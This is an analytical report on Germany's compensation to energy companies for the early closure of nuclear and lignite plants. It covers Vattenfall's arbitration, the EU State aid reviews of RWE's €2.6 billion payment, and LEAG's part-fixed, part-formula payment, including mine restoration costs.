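Friends of the Earth Germany (BUND) welcomed the agreement but called the compensation much too high, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The most detailed criticism came from Irrek (2021), a professor of energy management, in *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen*. He subtracted cash costs of €27.52 per MWh, based on Brokdorf's published accounts, from an average electricity price of €43.11. This left a pre-tax surplus of €15.59, less than half the agreed price. When he subtracted only the costs that vary with output, the surplus was between €13.73 and €24.47, depending on which costs he counted.

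Irrek called this a rough estimate, and it probably understates the loss. His electricity prices go back to August 2011, whereas the settlement concerned electricity from 2019 onwards. His costs come from 2011 to 2016, when operators paid the fuel tax, which no longer existed by 2019. Brokdorf's accounts for those years probably include the tax, since Irrek left out 2017 partly because tax-related credits had distorted the figures. Still, at Irrek's electricity price, a surplus of €33.22 would require cash costs of less than €10, about a third of his figure, and it isn't clear that removing the tax would lower them that far.

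E.ON's behaviour is also evidence of what the electricity was worth. E.ON was the main company that could still use it, and it refused to pay more than €13.92 per MWh in 2021. It had agreed to pay €27.83 in 2019, but it owned half of the seller and so in effect got half of the money back, which made its real cost about €13.92 then too. Vattenfall argued that neither the government nor the courts could use the 2019 price as a benchmark, because E.ON had few rivals as a buyer and the 2018 law put Vattenfall under pressure to sell. That is a good reason to think the electricity was worth more than E.ON paid, but it doesn't show that it was worth €33.22.

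Overall the price looks generous, though the published figures don't show by how much. The government had some room to pay less, because the court had said that appropriate compensation need not cover the full value. Irrek made the same point but thought lawyers would have to check how far below €33.22 the state could go.

### Why it cost more than the government had expected

When parliament passed the failed law in 2018, the government expected to pay at most about €1 billion. In 2021, compensation for the unusable volumes alone came to €2.29 billion. Part of the increase arose because the 2018 law required the companies to try to sell their volumes first, and would then have compensated only half of what remained at Vattenfall's Krümmel plant and two-thirds of what remained at its Brunsbüttel plant.

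If E.ON had taken the same volumes as it did under the settlement, the 2018 law would have covered 14 TWh from Krümmel, 4.9 TWh from Brunsbüttel and 25.9 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich, or 44.8 TWh in total. At €33.22 per MWh, that comes to about €1.5 billion. On this estimate, the new treatment of Vattenfall's volumes explains about €0.8 billion of the increase. The remaining €0.5 billion or more must come from a higher price, or from the government having expected E.ON to buy more.

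Environment minister Svenja Schulze said the price was significantly lower than the companies' original demands, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. Vattenfall called the result conservative but acceptable. It received about 30% of the €4.7 billion it had claimed in arbitration, but opening claims are often inflated, so this is weak evidence of whether the state got a good deal.

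### How the EU's State aid review ended

The settlement did not need formal approval from the European Commission, which ended its review without a formal investigation or decision. The EU's Court of Justice does not count damages that a state owes as State aid. According to the German government's bill, the Commission therefore told the government that it did not have to notify the payments as long as they went no further than the Constitutional Court required.

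Germany had also relied on an informal answer from Brussels in 2018, but the 2018 law could take effect only with a binding one. The 2021 amendment instead set a fixed starting date of 31 October 2021. It also required the state to reclaim the money with interest if the Commission or an EU court later found the payments to be unlawful aid. Vattenfall thought this clause was unnecessary. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged in June 2021, and the payments fell due a month after the amendment took effect.

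### Vattenfall's case at the World Bank's arbitration centre

Vattenfall also filed a claim against Germany in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre in Washington. It did so under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement that lets foreign energy investors take a state to arbitration. Vattenfall alleged that the 2011 law had unlawfully expropriated its investments, discriminated against it and broken Germany's commitments, among other breaches. Germany denied this and disputed the arbitrators' jurisdiction.

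UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record kept by the UN's trade and development body, puts the claim at €4.7 billion. This is an imprecise measure of what Vattenfall thought the closures had cost it, because the case originally included two complaints about the nuclear fuel tax, which Germany tried and failed to have dismissed early on. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) also records that Vattenfall repeatedly reduced its claim as Krümmel sold electricity volumes and salvaged parts.

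Germany's best argument against the case came from EU law. In March 2018 the Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* that an investment treaty between two EU countries could not send disputes to private arbitrators, because they might have to interpret EU law without being part of the EU's court system. Germany argued that the same applied to Vattenfall's claim, but the arbitrators disagreed in August 2018. Germany then tried to have the whole tribunal disqualified, but failed in 2019 and again in 2020, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*.

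By the end of April 2021 the case had cost Germany €25.5 million, including €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants. The accountants' fees suggest that much of the work was about valuing the loss. The arbitrators held a second hearing in November 2020, and the parties were due to file their final arguments in April 2021, but the case was suspended in March because of the settlement. On 1 November, the day after the amendment took effect, Vattenfall asked to end the case. The arbitrators did so on 9 November, nine and a half years after it began, without deciding whether Germany had broken the treaty. Each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's.

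### Whether the arbitration raised the price

The environment ministry told the Bundestag that the arbitration had no influence on the amount of compensation. RWE received the same €33.22 per MWh as Vattenfall although it was not a party to the case, which supports this claim. The Constitutional Court had also required compensation regardless of what the arbitrators decided.

Neither point is conclusive. The court had objected to unequal treatment, so if the government had offered Vattenfall more to end the arbitration, it would have been hard to offer RWE less. The government also had a strong reason to deny that the arbitration influenced the payment. If it had admitted paying extra to end the case, it would have conceded that the payment exceeded what the court required, and the Commission might then have examined it as State aid.

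The contract shows that ending the case mattered to the government. Under the Bundesregierung's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), Vattenfall could not be paid until it had asked to end the arbitration. A company that broke its promise not to start a new investment-treaty case over the settlement would have to repay everything with interest.

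Boué (2021) argues in *Vattenfall vs. Germany* that Germany gave in just as the threat was disappearing. He thinks Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. On 3 March 2021, two days before the settlement, an adviser to the Court of Justice said that EU law also barred arbitration between EU investors and EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty, so Vattenfall might not have been able to enforce a victory. Boué compares the government to someone who pays a ransom after the kidnappers have lost their hostage, and suspects that it wanted to avoid a political fight over the treaty.

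Boué is right that Germany's position was improving, but he leaves out the Constitutional Court. Even without the arbitration, Germany would have owed Vattenfall a substantial sum, so the arbitration explains at most the difference between that sum and €1.425 billion. The adviser's opinion was also not binding, and courts outside the EU might have enforced an award even if European courts refused.

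The arbitration probably had some effect. Vattenfall's recorded claim was about €3.3 billion higher than its settlement, so even a 10% chance of losing that much more would have justified paying up to €330 million to remove the risk. This gave the government less reason to hold out for a lower price. But most of Vattenfall's bargaining power came from its two victories at the Constitutional Court, which would have forced the state to pay in any case. In November 2022 Germany announced that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, as Agence Europe reported.

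## The payment to RWE: estimating profits from plants that no longer run

The main nuclear payments were calculated from a volume of electricity and a price per MWh, but there is no such formula for the €2.6 billion RWE was granted for lignite. The closure law of August 2020 states the total without dividing it between plants, or between lost profits and the cost of replanning the mines. Germany then had to show the European Commission that the sum did not exceed RWE's losses. Its calculation of December 2020 did not convince the Commission, but a very different one in December 2022 did, although the sum had not changed.

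Both calculations compared the net present value (NPV) of the payment with the NPV of the profits RWE would lose by closing its plants early. If the lost profits were larger, the Commission could conclude that Germany was not overpaying. The comparison did not settle whether German law required any payment.

### The 2020 calculation: profits until 2061

Germany used models from a consultancy, r2b energy consulting. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the decision that opened the investigation, describes roughly these steps:

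1. Simulate the European electricity system up to 2040 to get hourly German power prices.
2. Simulate hour by hour whether each lignite unit would run, and what it would earn after its costs.
3. Do this with and without the closure law, and add up the difference.
4. Convert the result to an NPV at a discount rate of 7.5%.

For prices up to 2023, Germany used futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. For the years after that, it used projections the International Energy Agency published in 2018. These put the price of emitting a tonne of CO2 at $25 in 2025 and $43 in 2040, in 2017 dollars.

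Germany also assumed that without the closure law RWE's units would have run for a total of 48 to 70 years from the year they opened. The European Commission calls these "additional" years in its final decision on RWE. That must be a mistake, because the newest units, Neurath F and G, opened in 2012, and the last plants in the model close in 2061, 49 years later.

On these assumptions, RWE would lose €1.525 billion in profits, slightly more than the €1.337 billion payment. The plants would have had to run until 2051 for the lost profits to exceed the payment. More than half of the estimate came from four units due to close after 2030. Without them, the lost profits came to €0.64 billion, less than half the payment.

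Three of those four units could run until the end of 2038 even under the closure law, so they stood to lose only profits from 2039 onward. At a discount rate of 7.5%, a euro earned in 2039 is worth about 25 cents in 2020. The profits must therefore have been very large before discounting. Germany also assumed that lignite plants would run for a decade after 2050, the year by which it then aimed to be greenhouse gas neutral.

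To support the long lifespans, Germany submitted a study by the consultancies EY and BET. They found that the closure law would reduce RWE's need for lignite by 388 to 605 million tonnes. But they estimated only the plants' need for lignite, not whether burning it would have been profitable. RWE's internal documents showed no plans to close units within ten years, and no detailed plans for the years after that.

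### The Commission's doubts

In March 2021 the European Commission opened a formal investigation because it doubted that the payment was the minimum necessary. It questioned the assumed lifespans of the plants because another study for the German government, on the cost of restoring the mines, had assumed that lignite plants last 40 to 55 years and that the last one would close in 2051. The Commission also suspected that Germany had left out some of the investment that very old plants would need.

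For example, Germany claimed another 14 years of profit for Niederaußem D, which opened in 1968 and closed at the end of 2020. The unit would have been 66 years old by the end of that period. Stricter EU emission standards were due to apply from August 2021, and Germany could not confirm that the unit complied even with the existing rules. The Commission doubted that it would have run beyond that month.

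The Commission also thought the 2018 price projections were out of date, because the carbon price had risen sharply in 2019 and cut the profits of lignite plants. In 2021 the carbon price averaged €53 a tonne, already well above what Germany had assumed for 2040.

It then asked whether a discount rate of 7.5% was enough to allow for the uncertainty of such long forecasts, or whether Germany should correct the payment later. The model was difficult to check because Germany had supplied detailed figures for only two units and no sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how much the result changes when the inputs change.

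The Commission had two further doubts about what to include in the comparison. RWE was to receive a separate payment for keeping one unit on standby before its closure, and the Commission thought this money might count towards the total. Germany had also presented a scenario in which plants due to close after 2030 would close three years sooner. This raised RWE's lost profits by €365 million, but it was unclear whether the government would use that option.

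The last doubt was about Germany's argument that early closure made restoring the mines more expensive. Its consultants put the extra cost for RWE at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, which alone would have exceeded the NPV of the payment. But they had worked from public information and from the Coal Commission's proposed closing dates, which differed from those in the law. Most of the extra cost came from replanning the Hambach mine, partly because the plans now had to preserve the forest beside it.

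It is debatable how much of that cost comes from closing power stations and how much from saving a forest. RWE also cites the early end of mining at Hambach as a considerable cost. In its 2019 accounts, it added €2.0 billion to its provisions for the mines, or about €1.4 billion excluding interest effects.

### The 2022 calculation: a few years of profit

In December 2022, Germany submitted a new calculation by r2b instead of defending the long forecast. The new calculation covered only the nine units due to close by March 2025. It included their profits until the end of 2026 at the latest, and for no more than three years after each unit closed. Germany claimed nothing for Niederaußem D or for the seven units that would close later.

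The new calculation used power and carbon futures prices from the German exchange EEX. For five units that had already closed, r2b averaged the prices over the two weeks before each closure. For the other four, it averaged them from 21 October to 4 November 2022.

The mining costs came from a 2022 study by the Öko-Institut, whose work critics of the payment often cited. The study put them at €1.50 in variable costs and €4.70 in fixed costs per MWh of heat in the lignite. For a plant that turns 40% of that heat into electricity, fuel costs €15.50 per MWh sold. The 2020 calculation had left out the fixed costs, which made lignite look more profitable than it was.

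When r2b deducted all of the mines' fixed costs, it treated them all as saved, which was stricter than even Greenpeace had asked for. Greenpeace estimated that closing plants saves only about 20% of these costs, since the mines still have to supply the remaining plants. So r2b probably understated what RWE lost.

The calculation also corrected for the effect of the closures on power prices. If the plants had stayed open, the extra electricity would have lowered prices, so RWE would have earned less per unit of power than the actual market price. To allow for this, r2b lowered the power price by 1.7% in 2023, with the reduction rising to 3.2% in 2026. It based these figures on studies of closing two nuclear plants with a combined capacity of 2.8 gigawatts, compared with 3.2 gigawatts for the lignite units.

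The estimate of lost profits was about €2.2 billion, compared with a payment of €1.7 billion. When the Commission approved the payment in December 2023, it said the lost profits were "measurably higher", according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*.

Several other choices kept the estimate low. Germany had capped power producers' revenue during the energy crisis, and r2b assumed the cap would last until April 2024. It ended in June 2023, and using that date would have added €181 million to the estimate. The calculation used a closing date of March 2025 for Neurath D and E, although they were due to close a year earlier. It also left out income from selling heat and the extra cost of restoring the mines.

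Green Planet Energy, a renewable electricity supplier, complained that nobody had explained why the count stopped in 2026. The European Commission replied that Germany had counted only as far as it needed to show that the lost profits exceeded the payment. The €2.2 billion therefore estimates only part of RWE's loss.

### Why three years was easier to believe

Power companies often sell electricity long before they produce it. In 2022, for example, a lignite operator can sell its output for 2025 and buy the emission allowances it will need to produce it. This practice, called hedging, fixes most of the profit in advance. According to the Commission, lignite operators typically hedge up to three years ahead, which is also about as far as the German market has enough buyers and sellers.

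In 2020 Germany needed the Commission to believe a forecast for the 2050s, but in 2022 it could point to prices at which RWE could actually have sold its electricity. The Commission decided that a sensitivity analysis was no longer necessary because the main inputs were market prices.

The Commission held Germany to the three-year limit. For the three units closing in 2025, r2b had counted €348 million of profit in 2025 and €131 million in 2026. The Commission disregarded the 2026 profits because RWE could not reliably have sold that electricity in 2022. This left €2.03 billion of estimated profit, still more than the €1.72 billion at which Germany valued the payment.

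Another advantage of the short horizon was that the Commission accepted a fixed sum. EU guidelines adopted in 2022 normally require a state to recalculate compensation if a coal plant closes more than three years after the award, but every unit in r2b's estimate closed sooner than that. LEAG's plants close much later, and part of its payment depends on a formula.

But if RWE normally sold its electricity up to three years ahead, as the hedging argument assumes, it would have sold much of its output for 2022 and 2023 before prices rose, and earned far less on it. The calculation instead values all the output at prices from a two-week period, usually just before closure. Spreading the sales over the preceding three years would have been more consistent with the hedging argument, and would probably have produced a much lower figure.

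### How the energy crisis changed the answer

The average German day-ahead power price was €30.50 per MWh in 2020, €96.80 in 2021 and €235.40 in 2022. Carbon prices rose too, but by much less. Gas and hard coal plants usually set the power price, so expensive gas raises the income of lignite plants without raising their fuel costs.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. A lignite plant with 40% efficiency emits about one tonne of CO2 per MWh of electricity. With the Öko-Institut's mining costs and the average prices for each year, it would have earned the following per MWh:

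| Year | Power price | Carbon cost | Mining cost | Left for the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | €30.50 | €25.10 | €15.50 | –€10.10 |
| 2021 | €96.80 | €53.10 | €15.50 | €28.20 |
| 2022 | €235.40 | €81.20 | €15.50 | €138.70 |

The last column uses spot prices, whereas r2b used futures, and it doesn't deduct fixed costs such as staff and maintenance. RWE's oldest units were also probably less efficient than the plant modelled here. Even so, lignite plants clearly earned too little in 2020 to cover the full cost of their fuel, and two years later they were extremely profitable.

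The three units that closed at the end of 2021 had a combined capacity of 910 megawatts. If they had run for 7,000 hours in 2022 and sold everything at the average price, they would have earned almost €0.9 billion after carbon and mining costs. This shows how r2b could reach a figure of €2.2 billion for such a short period.

About €1.7 billion of that total came from five units that closed in 2021 and 2022. They had opened between 1962 and 1972 and had a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. In the 2020 calculation, 12 units including these five were worth only €0.64 billion, even with decades of further operation. The NPVs probably refer to different years, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

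Eight local energy companies objected that Germany was using wartime prices to justify a sum it had promised under completely different conditions. The objection is partly right, because the windows for five of the eight units with lost profits fell after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But prices had already tripled in 2021, before the invasion.

The Commission thought it reasonable to use profit expectations from just before each closure, because those were the profits RWE knew it was giving up then. This is a fair way to check whether RWE ended up overpaid, but it helps little in judging whether Germany made a good deal in 2020, when both sides expected much lower prices. Given the information available in 2020, €2.6 billion looks generous.

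The payment was a fixed sum, so the crisis did not increase it, but it did make the payment easier to defend. RWE also benefited because Neurath D and E stayed on the market for 15 more months. Germany argued that the extra income helped offset what RWE would lose by closing its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038. r2b's calculation does not include those eight years of lost production.

### What the instalments were worth

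RWE's ten instalments, four of €173 million and then six of €318 million, fall due at the end of each year from 2020 to 2029. The Commission's decision expresses RWE's lost profits "in 2022 terms". If this means the end of 2022, the instalments have the following values at a rate of 7.5%:

| Instalments due | Amount | Value at the end of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 and 2021 | €0.35 billion | €0.39 billion |
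| 2022 and 2023 | €0.35 billion | €0.33 billion |
| 2024 to 2029 | €1.91 billion | €1.39 billion |
| All ten | €2.6 billion | €2.11 billion |

The eight instalments due from 2022 come to €1.72 billion, exactly the figure in the decision. Germany may have left out the two earlier ones because it claimed no lost profits before 2022. But all ten instalments come to €1.70 billion if discounted to the end of 2019, so the match could be a coincidence. The decision does not show the discounting year by year. It mentions that inflation, expected to be 2% after 2025, also reduces the value of the later payments, but not whether Germany deducted this separately.

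The treatment of the first two instalments matters because the payment and the estimated profits were close. If all ten instalments are counted, the payment is worth €2.11 billion, slightly more than the €2.03 billion in profits that the Commission accepted. But RWE had received nothing by the time of the decision. If it got the first four instalments together at the end of 2023 without interest, the whole payment was worth about €2.03 billion at the end of 2022, almost the same as the profits.

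This is not evidence of an error, because adding the €181 million that r2b left out due to the revenue cap would put the lost profits above the payment again, even at €2.11 billion. But the payment may have been close to the profits that Germany counted, rather than well below them.

A high discount rate made Germany's case harder in the 2020 calculation, because many of the lost profits lay further in the future than the payments. It made the case easier in 2022, because the payments continued until 2029 while the profits stopped in 2026. Without discounting, the €2.6 billion payment is larger than the €2.3 billion in lost profits.

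Germany told the Commission that a different discount rate would not change the outcome. This seems true if only the eight later instalments count. At 3.5%, the rate RWE used in its own calculations, those instalments are worth €1.98 billion. All ten instalments would be worth €2.34 billion, probably more than the lost profits at that rate. There is also a good argument for discounting the payments at a lower rate than the profits, since money owed by the German government is much safer than income from a coal plant.

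### RWE's own claim

In 2019, RWE calculated a loss of €8.7 billion, made up of €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in additional costs. The company used this figure to argue that €2.6 billion was only partial compensation and could not be too much. Its figure for lost profits was more than three times Germany's 2020 estimate, and its additional costs were well above the €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion that the government's consultants had found for the mines.

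Some of the difference between the two profit estimates probably comes from the discount rate. A euro earned 20 years from now is worth 50 cents today at RWE's rate of 3.5% and 24 cents at Germany's 7.5%. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG put the industry average at 5.2%. The decision does not give the power prices or plant lifespans behind RWE's figure. The Commission did not need to test that figure, because Germany's lower estimate was enough to justify the payment.

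RWE's claim was about 15 times the €570 million in book value that its two youngest units would still have had in March 2030. The two figures measure different things, since book value excludes future profits. The €570 million also excludes the mines, as well as future inspections and improvements, which cost €60 million to €70 million per unit about every four years.

### Whether the plants would have closed anyway

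If a plant would have closed on the same date without the law, its owner loses nothing. Many critics thought this was true of much of RWE's fleet. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, argued that rising carbon prices and the cost of meeting environmental rules would have ended lignite power well before 2038. Climate Action Network, citing an article by the energy news service Argus Media, said carbon prices almost halved the profitability of modern lignite plants after 2024.

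The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, looked at the plants' age instead. Coal plants around the world have closed after 46 years on average, and by that standard the original German schedule brought forward the closure of only three RWE units. Two local energy companies went further and said that the payments were keeping plants open. They cited a 2020 study by the Öko-Institut and an analysis, on the website of the think tank Ember, of whether Germany's lignite plants were now worthless.

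RWE replied that once a plant is built, its construction cost doesn't affect whether to keep running it. An owner keeps running a plant as long as its income exceeds the costs that stopping would save, and for lignite those savings are small. Most of a mine's costs continue even if it produces less, and changing the mining plan is expensive, so it can make sense to keep a plant open even when it looks unprofitable on its own. RWE also expected high gas prices and the nuclear exit to help lignite.

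Germany responded to the claim that the payment would keep plants open by saying that the law sets only the latest closing dates. RWE gets the same money if it closes a plant sooner, so it has no reason to wait. This is a good answer, but it also supports the critics on one point, because the state pays in full even if the market, rather than the law, closes a plant early.

The European Commission relied mainly on the 2022 calculation, which showed that the plants were profitable. This is convincing for the years up to 2025, because an owner would hardly have closed lignite plants voluntarily during the energy crisis. But the calculation does not cover the 2030s, where the critics' case was strongest. The Commission never had to decide whether Neurath F and G would have run until 2038, because a few years of profit from older plants were enough to justify the whole payment.

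ClientEarth objected that if profits from plants that had closed by 2025 were enough to justify the €2.6 billion, the money seemed to cover past losses rather than persuade RWE to close anything else. The Commission answered that RWE had closed its first units expecting to be paid, because it had been promised the money, first in a law and later in a contract. That seems right, so the payment could still have influenced RWE's decisions even though it arrived afterwards.

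Greenpeace also argued that the payment would not change what RWE did, and that Germany had greatly overestimated the lost profits. It wanted lower profit forecasts, a deduction for the fixed costs that RWE would save, and a limit of three years per plant. With all three changes, it calculated at most €154 million for RWE. Germany later adopted the three-year limit and deducted more of the mines' fixed costs than Greenpeace had proposed, but still calculated €2.2 billion because it used higher power prices.

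### How far the counterfactual decides the sum

The estimates of RWE's lost profits cover an enormous range:

| Estimate | Profits counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenpeace, 2021 | Three years per plant, with lower profit forecasts | At most €0.15 billion |
| Germany, 2020, without the four units closing after 2030 | Several decades | €0.64 billion |
| Germany, 2020, all units | Until 2061 | €1.53 billion |
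| Germany, 2022, as the Commission accepted it | 2022 to 2025 | €2.03 billion |
| RWE, 2019 | Decades, at a low discount rate | €5.5 billion |

The highest estimate is about 36 times the lowest. The estimates refer to different years and don't all cover the same plants, but most of the variation comes from assumptions about what would have happened without the closure law. A longer period doesn't always produce a higher estimate, because four years at crisis prices were worth more than four decades at the prices Germany expected in 2020.

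The valuation date was probably the most important choice. If the Commission had finished assessing the payment in early 2021, when lignite was barely profitable, Germany might have had to reduce it. To limit the role of luck, a government can agree with the owner in advance on the valuation date and the source of the prices. It can also average prices over several years, so that a brief spike or slump has less influence.

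The choice between profit and book value matters just as much. By the time they closed, RWE would have fully written down all eight units that account for the estimated €2.2 billion in profits, so compensation based on book value would have been zero. Using book value avoids guessing at future prices, but here it would have ignored those profits.

The 2022 estimate used market prices, which made it much easier to check than the forecast it replaced. Those prices were available only because companies can sell electricity and buy emission allowances years ahead. For a product without such a futures market, the owner and the government would still have to argue about forecasts.

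## The payment to LEAG: part fixed, part dependent on later market prices

The futures prices that justified RWE's payment were of little use for LEAG. LEAG's plants close between 2028 and 2038, so most of the output it would lose was too far in the future to have a reliable market price. The European Commission listed "Forgone profits reach far into the future" first among its grounds for opening the 2021 investigation.

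FÖS (2020), a German think tank that works on environmental taxes and subsidies, cites an Öko-Institut calculation that put fair compensation for LEAG at about €0.77 billion, less than half of the €1.75 billion the law granted.

### The EU rule on late closures

LEAG's first plants close on 31 December 2028, just over three years after the Commission approved the compensation, so the EU's three-year rule on recalculating compensation applies to all of its closures. The rule makes sense here because a fixed sum for a plant that closes in 2035 would rely on a forecast of power and carbon prices ten years ahead. The owner can refuse to sign if the sum looks too low, so errors in an agreed sum are probably more often in the owner's favour.

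Germany and LEAG therefore agreed to split the payment into a fixed part and a part that depends on later prices. The Commission accepted this in principle on 4 June 2024, according to the amended contract that the economy ministry put to parliament (*Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland*, Bundestag, 2025).

The news agency dpa reported that €1.2 billion is fixed, regardless of when LEAG stops burning coal, and covers mine restoration and social costs. The social costs are mainly payments to workers whose pension or new job pays less than their old job. LEAG gets some or all of the other €550 million only if its plants would have been profitable after their legal closing dates.

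The amended contract is hard to reconcile with the figure of €1.2 billion. It provides for five fixed instalments of €91.5 million from 2025 to 2029, or €457.5 million in total. The state also refunds extra deposits that LEAG had already made, which come to about €377 million, judging by the instalments given in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025), the committee report on the change in the law. The total is about €834 million, and the contract does not show where the other €370 million or so comes from. If €834 million is the whole fixed part, slightly more than half of the €1.75 billion depends on the formula.

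### How the formula works

The formula estimates what each closed unit would have earned in a given year if it had still been running:

1. Take the price of electricity for delivery in that year, averaged over all trading days of the year before. Adjust it for how far the unit's running hours beat the average spot price in its last three years of operation.
2. Add side income, for example from selling heat or gypsum.
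3. Subtract the cost of lignite, other materials and emission allowances. The allowance price is also an average of the previous year's futures.
4. Subtract the fixed costs that LEAG saves by not running the unit and digging its coal.
5. Multiply the result by the unit's capacity and by the number of hours in which running would have covered its variable costs. Reduce this if the unit used fewer of its profitable hours in practice than it could have.

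The contract fixes several inputs. Lignite is set at €1.97 per MWh of heat. The power station's avoidable fixed costs are set at €13.24 per MWh of electricity for the units at Schwarze Pumpe, Lippendorf R and Boxberg Q and R, and €19.52 for the other, older units. The mine's avoidable fixed costs add €9.31 or €11.28, rising to €14.03 or €16.91 in the last three years counted, presumably because more of a mine's costs can be avoided over time. All these amounts rise with inflation from 2025.

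LEAG must submit its figures by 30 June each year, and the Bundesnetzagentur then sets the payment. The agency repeats the calculation for up to five years after each unit's closing date, but never beyond 2042. A unit that closes at the end of 2028 is therefore included in the calculation from 2029 to 2033, and one that closes at the end of 2038 only from 2039 to 2042. If the result for a unit is zero or negative two years in a row, the calculation ends for that unit, even if prices recover later.

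The compensation has an overall ceiling of €1.75 billion and a yearly limit of about €91.5 million from 2029 to 2039, though LEAG can carry any unused part of the yearly limit forward. Any amount above the yearly limit is deferred to a later year without interest. The last fixed instalment uses almost all of the 2029 limit, so LEAG can't receive much under the formula before 2030.

### A worked example

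This example covers the first year after one of the newer units closes. The unit has a capacity of 500 megawatts and an efficiency of 40%, and emits about one tonne of CO2 per MWh of electricity. It would have sold its power for an assumed €100 per MWh. The example leaves out side income, minor materials and inflation.

| Per MWh of electricity | Carbon at €50 a tonne | Carbon at €90 a tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
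| Power price | €100.00 | €100.00 |
| Lignite | –€4.93 | –€4.93 |
| Emission allowances | –€50.00 | –€90.00 |
| Avoidable fixed costs, plant and mine | –€22.55 | –€22.55 |
| Result | €22.52 | –€17.48 |

With the low carbon price, 5,000 profitable hours and a usage factor of 0.9, the state would owe:

€22.52 × 500 × 5,000 × 0.9 = about €51 million

With the high carbon price it would owe nothing. At a power price of €100, the result reaches zero when carbon costs about €72.50.

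In reality the power price would rise with the carbon price, because gas plants often set the power price and they also have to buy allowances. An efficient gas plant emits a little less than 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so an extra €40 per tonne might add €15 per MWh to the power price. The unit would still be about €2.50 short. An older unit has higher fixed costs and burns more lignite per MWh. At an efficiency of 36%, it would earn only about €8 per MWh even with carbon at €50.

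### Where the formula is generous and where it is strict

The formula removes most of the guesswork about prices and averages them over a whole year, whereas two weeks of prices determined the result for most of RWE's units. But it still requires an assumption about how a closed plant would have operated, which it bases on the plant's last three years of operation.

Some features favour LEAG. Unlike RWE's estimate, the formula does not correct for the effect of the extra electricity on power prices. It also deducts fixed costs per MWh produced, so the deduction is small for a unit with few profitable hours, even though closing that unit would save a full year of staff and maintenance costs. On the other hand, a plant that runs only in the most expensive hours earns a higher average price, and the formula does not update this advantage after closure. The five-year limit is also strict for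 any plant that could have run longer.

A second formula covers briquettes and lignite dust, which LEAG makes from coal and sells as fuel. The Bundesnetzagentur will apply it once, in 2031, to cover 2031 to 2033, using average sales from 2028 to 2030. LEAG gets nothing under this formula if the Welzow-Süd mine closes permanently before the end of 2030.

Checking all this costs little compared with the sums involved. According to the committee report to the Bundestag, the Bundesnetzagentur needs four more posts, costing about €0.6 million a year, and €0.8 million at the start for outside experts.

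LEAG loses the lost-profit payment for a unit if it closes that unit before its legal date, unless the government has moved the date forward after one of its official reviews. RWE, by contrast, gets the same money however early it closes. The rule for LEAG makes sense as a test of loss, because the law didn't cause a closure that the owner chose to make early. But the rule might also lead LEAG to keep a slightly unprofitable unit running until 2035 in the hope that prices rise afterwards. The effect is probably small, because a plant losing money before its closing date is unlikely to qualify for a payment afterwards.

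### Why early closure makes restoration more expensive

German mine operators have to restore the land no matter when they stop mining, so LEAG owed most of the restoration cost anyway. The compensation is meant to cover only the extra cost of stopping early. This consists mainly of additional post-mining costs and lost compound interest on the company's savings, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

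The first part comes from how opencast mines work. An operator normally fills the old side of the pit with earth it removes from the advancing side. If digging stops early, the pit has a different shape than planned, and some of the earth needed to fill it is still in the ground. The company has to redesign slopes and lakes, and may have to move earth without any coal to sell.

The second part arises even if the work costs the same. Suppose restoration will cost €100 million and savings earn 3% a year. If the bill is due in 20 years, the company needs to set aside €55 million today. If it is due in ten years, the company needs €74 million, so early closure costs it €19 million in today's money.

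The justification for both parts depends on when the mine would otherwise have closed, but only the formula-based payment varies with whether the plants would have stayed profitable. The fixed payment is owed either way. Bernhard Herrmann, a Green member of parliament, argued in 2024 that renewables would push coal plants out of the market anyway and that the staged payment would therefore save taxpayers money, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU “in principle” approves €1.75 bln phase-out compensation*. If he is right, LEAG will receive little or nothing under the formula. But the state will still have paid for the extra restoration costs, much of which would have arisen without the law.

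There is still a reasonable case for fixing this part, because LEAG has to replan its mines and make promises to its workers years before anyone knows what power will cost in the 2030s. But it means Germany protected itself more carefully against overpaying for profits than for costs.

### How the restoration money is protected

The instalments go to two special companies, one for Brandenburg and one for Saxony, which hold savings for restoring the mines. This reduces the risk that LEAG or its owner, the Czech energy group EPH, spends the money and leaves the states with the pits. Under the amended contract, LEAG can withdraw money in only three cases, each with the consent of the mining authority:

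- It has completed the restoration work planned for a year and wants its costs back. The remaining assets must still cover all remaining work in that state.
- The special company holds over 10% more than the remaining work will cost. LEAG may take out the surplus above that margin, up to a total of €102 million in Brandenburg and €110 million in Saxony, plus interest.
- LEAG has paid in its own money in case the formula yields nothing, and the state then pays after all. LEAG may take out the same amount if the 10% margin remains.

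The third case matters because the savings plans could otherwise rely on compensation that never arrives. If LEAG has provided this cover, it bears the risk of low lignite profits instead of the restoration fund. The safeguards also depend on an accurate estimate of the remaining work, which LEAG and the two states settle each year. If they underestimate it, even a 10% margin may be too small.

### Whether the public is paying the polluter's bill

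ClientEarth (2021) objected that the contract paid for additional mine restoration, although the coal exit law provided compensation only for the power plants and left restoration costs to the mine operators. Elsewhere, ClientEarth argued that the money far exceeded lost profits and was really a payment for closing.

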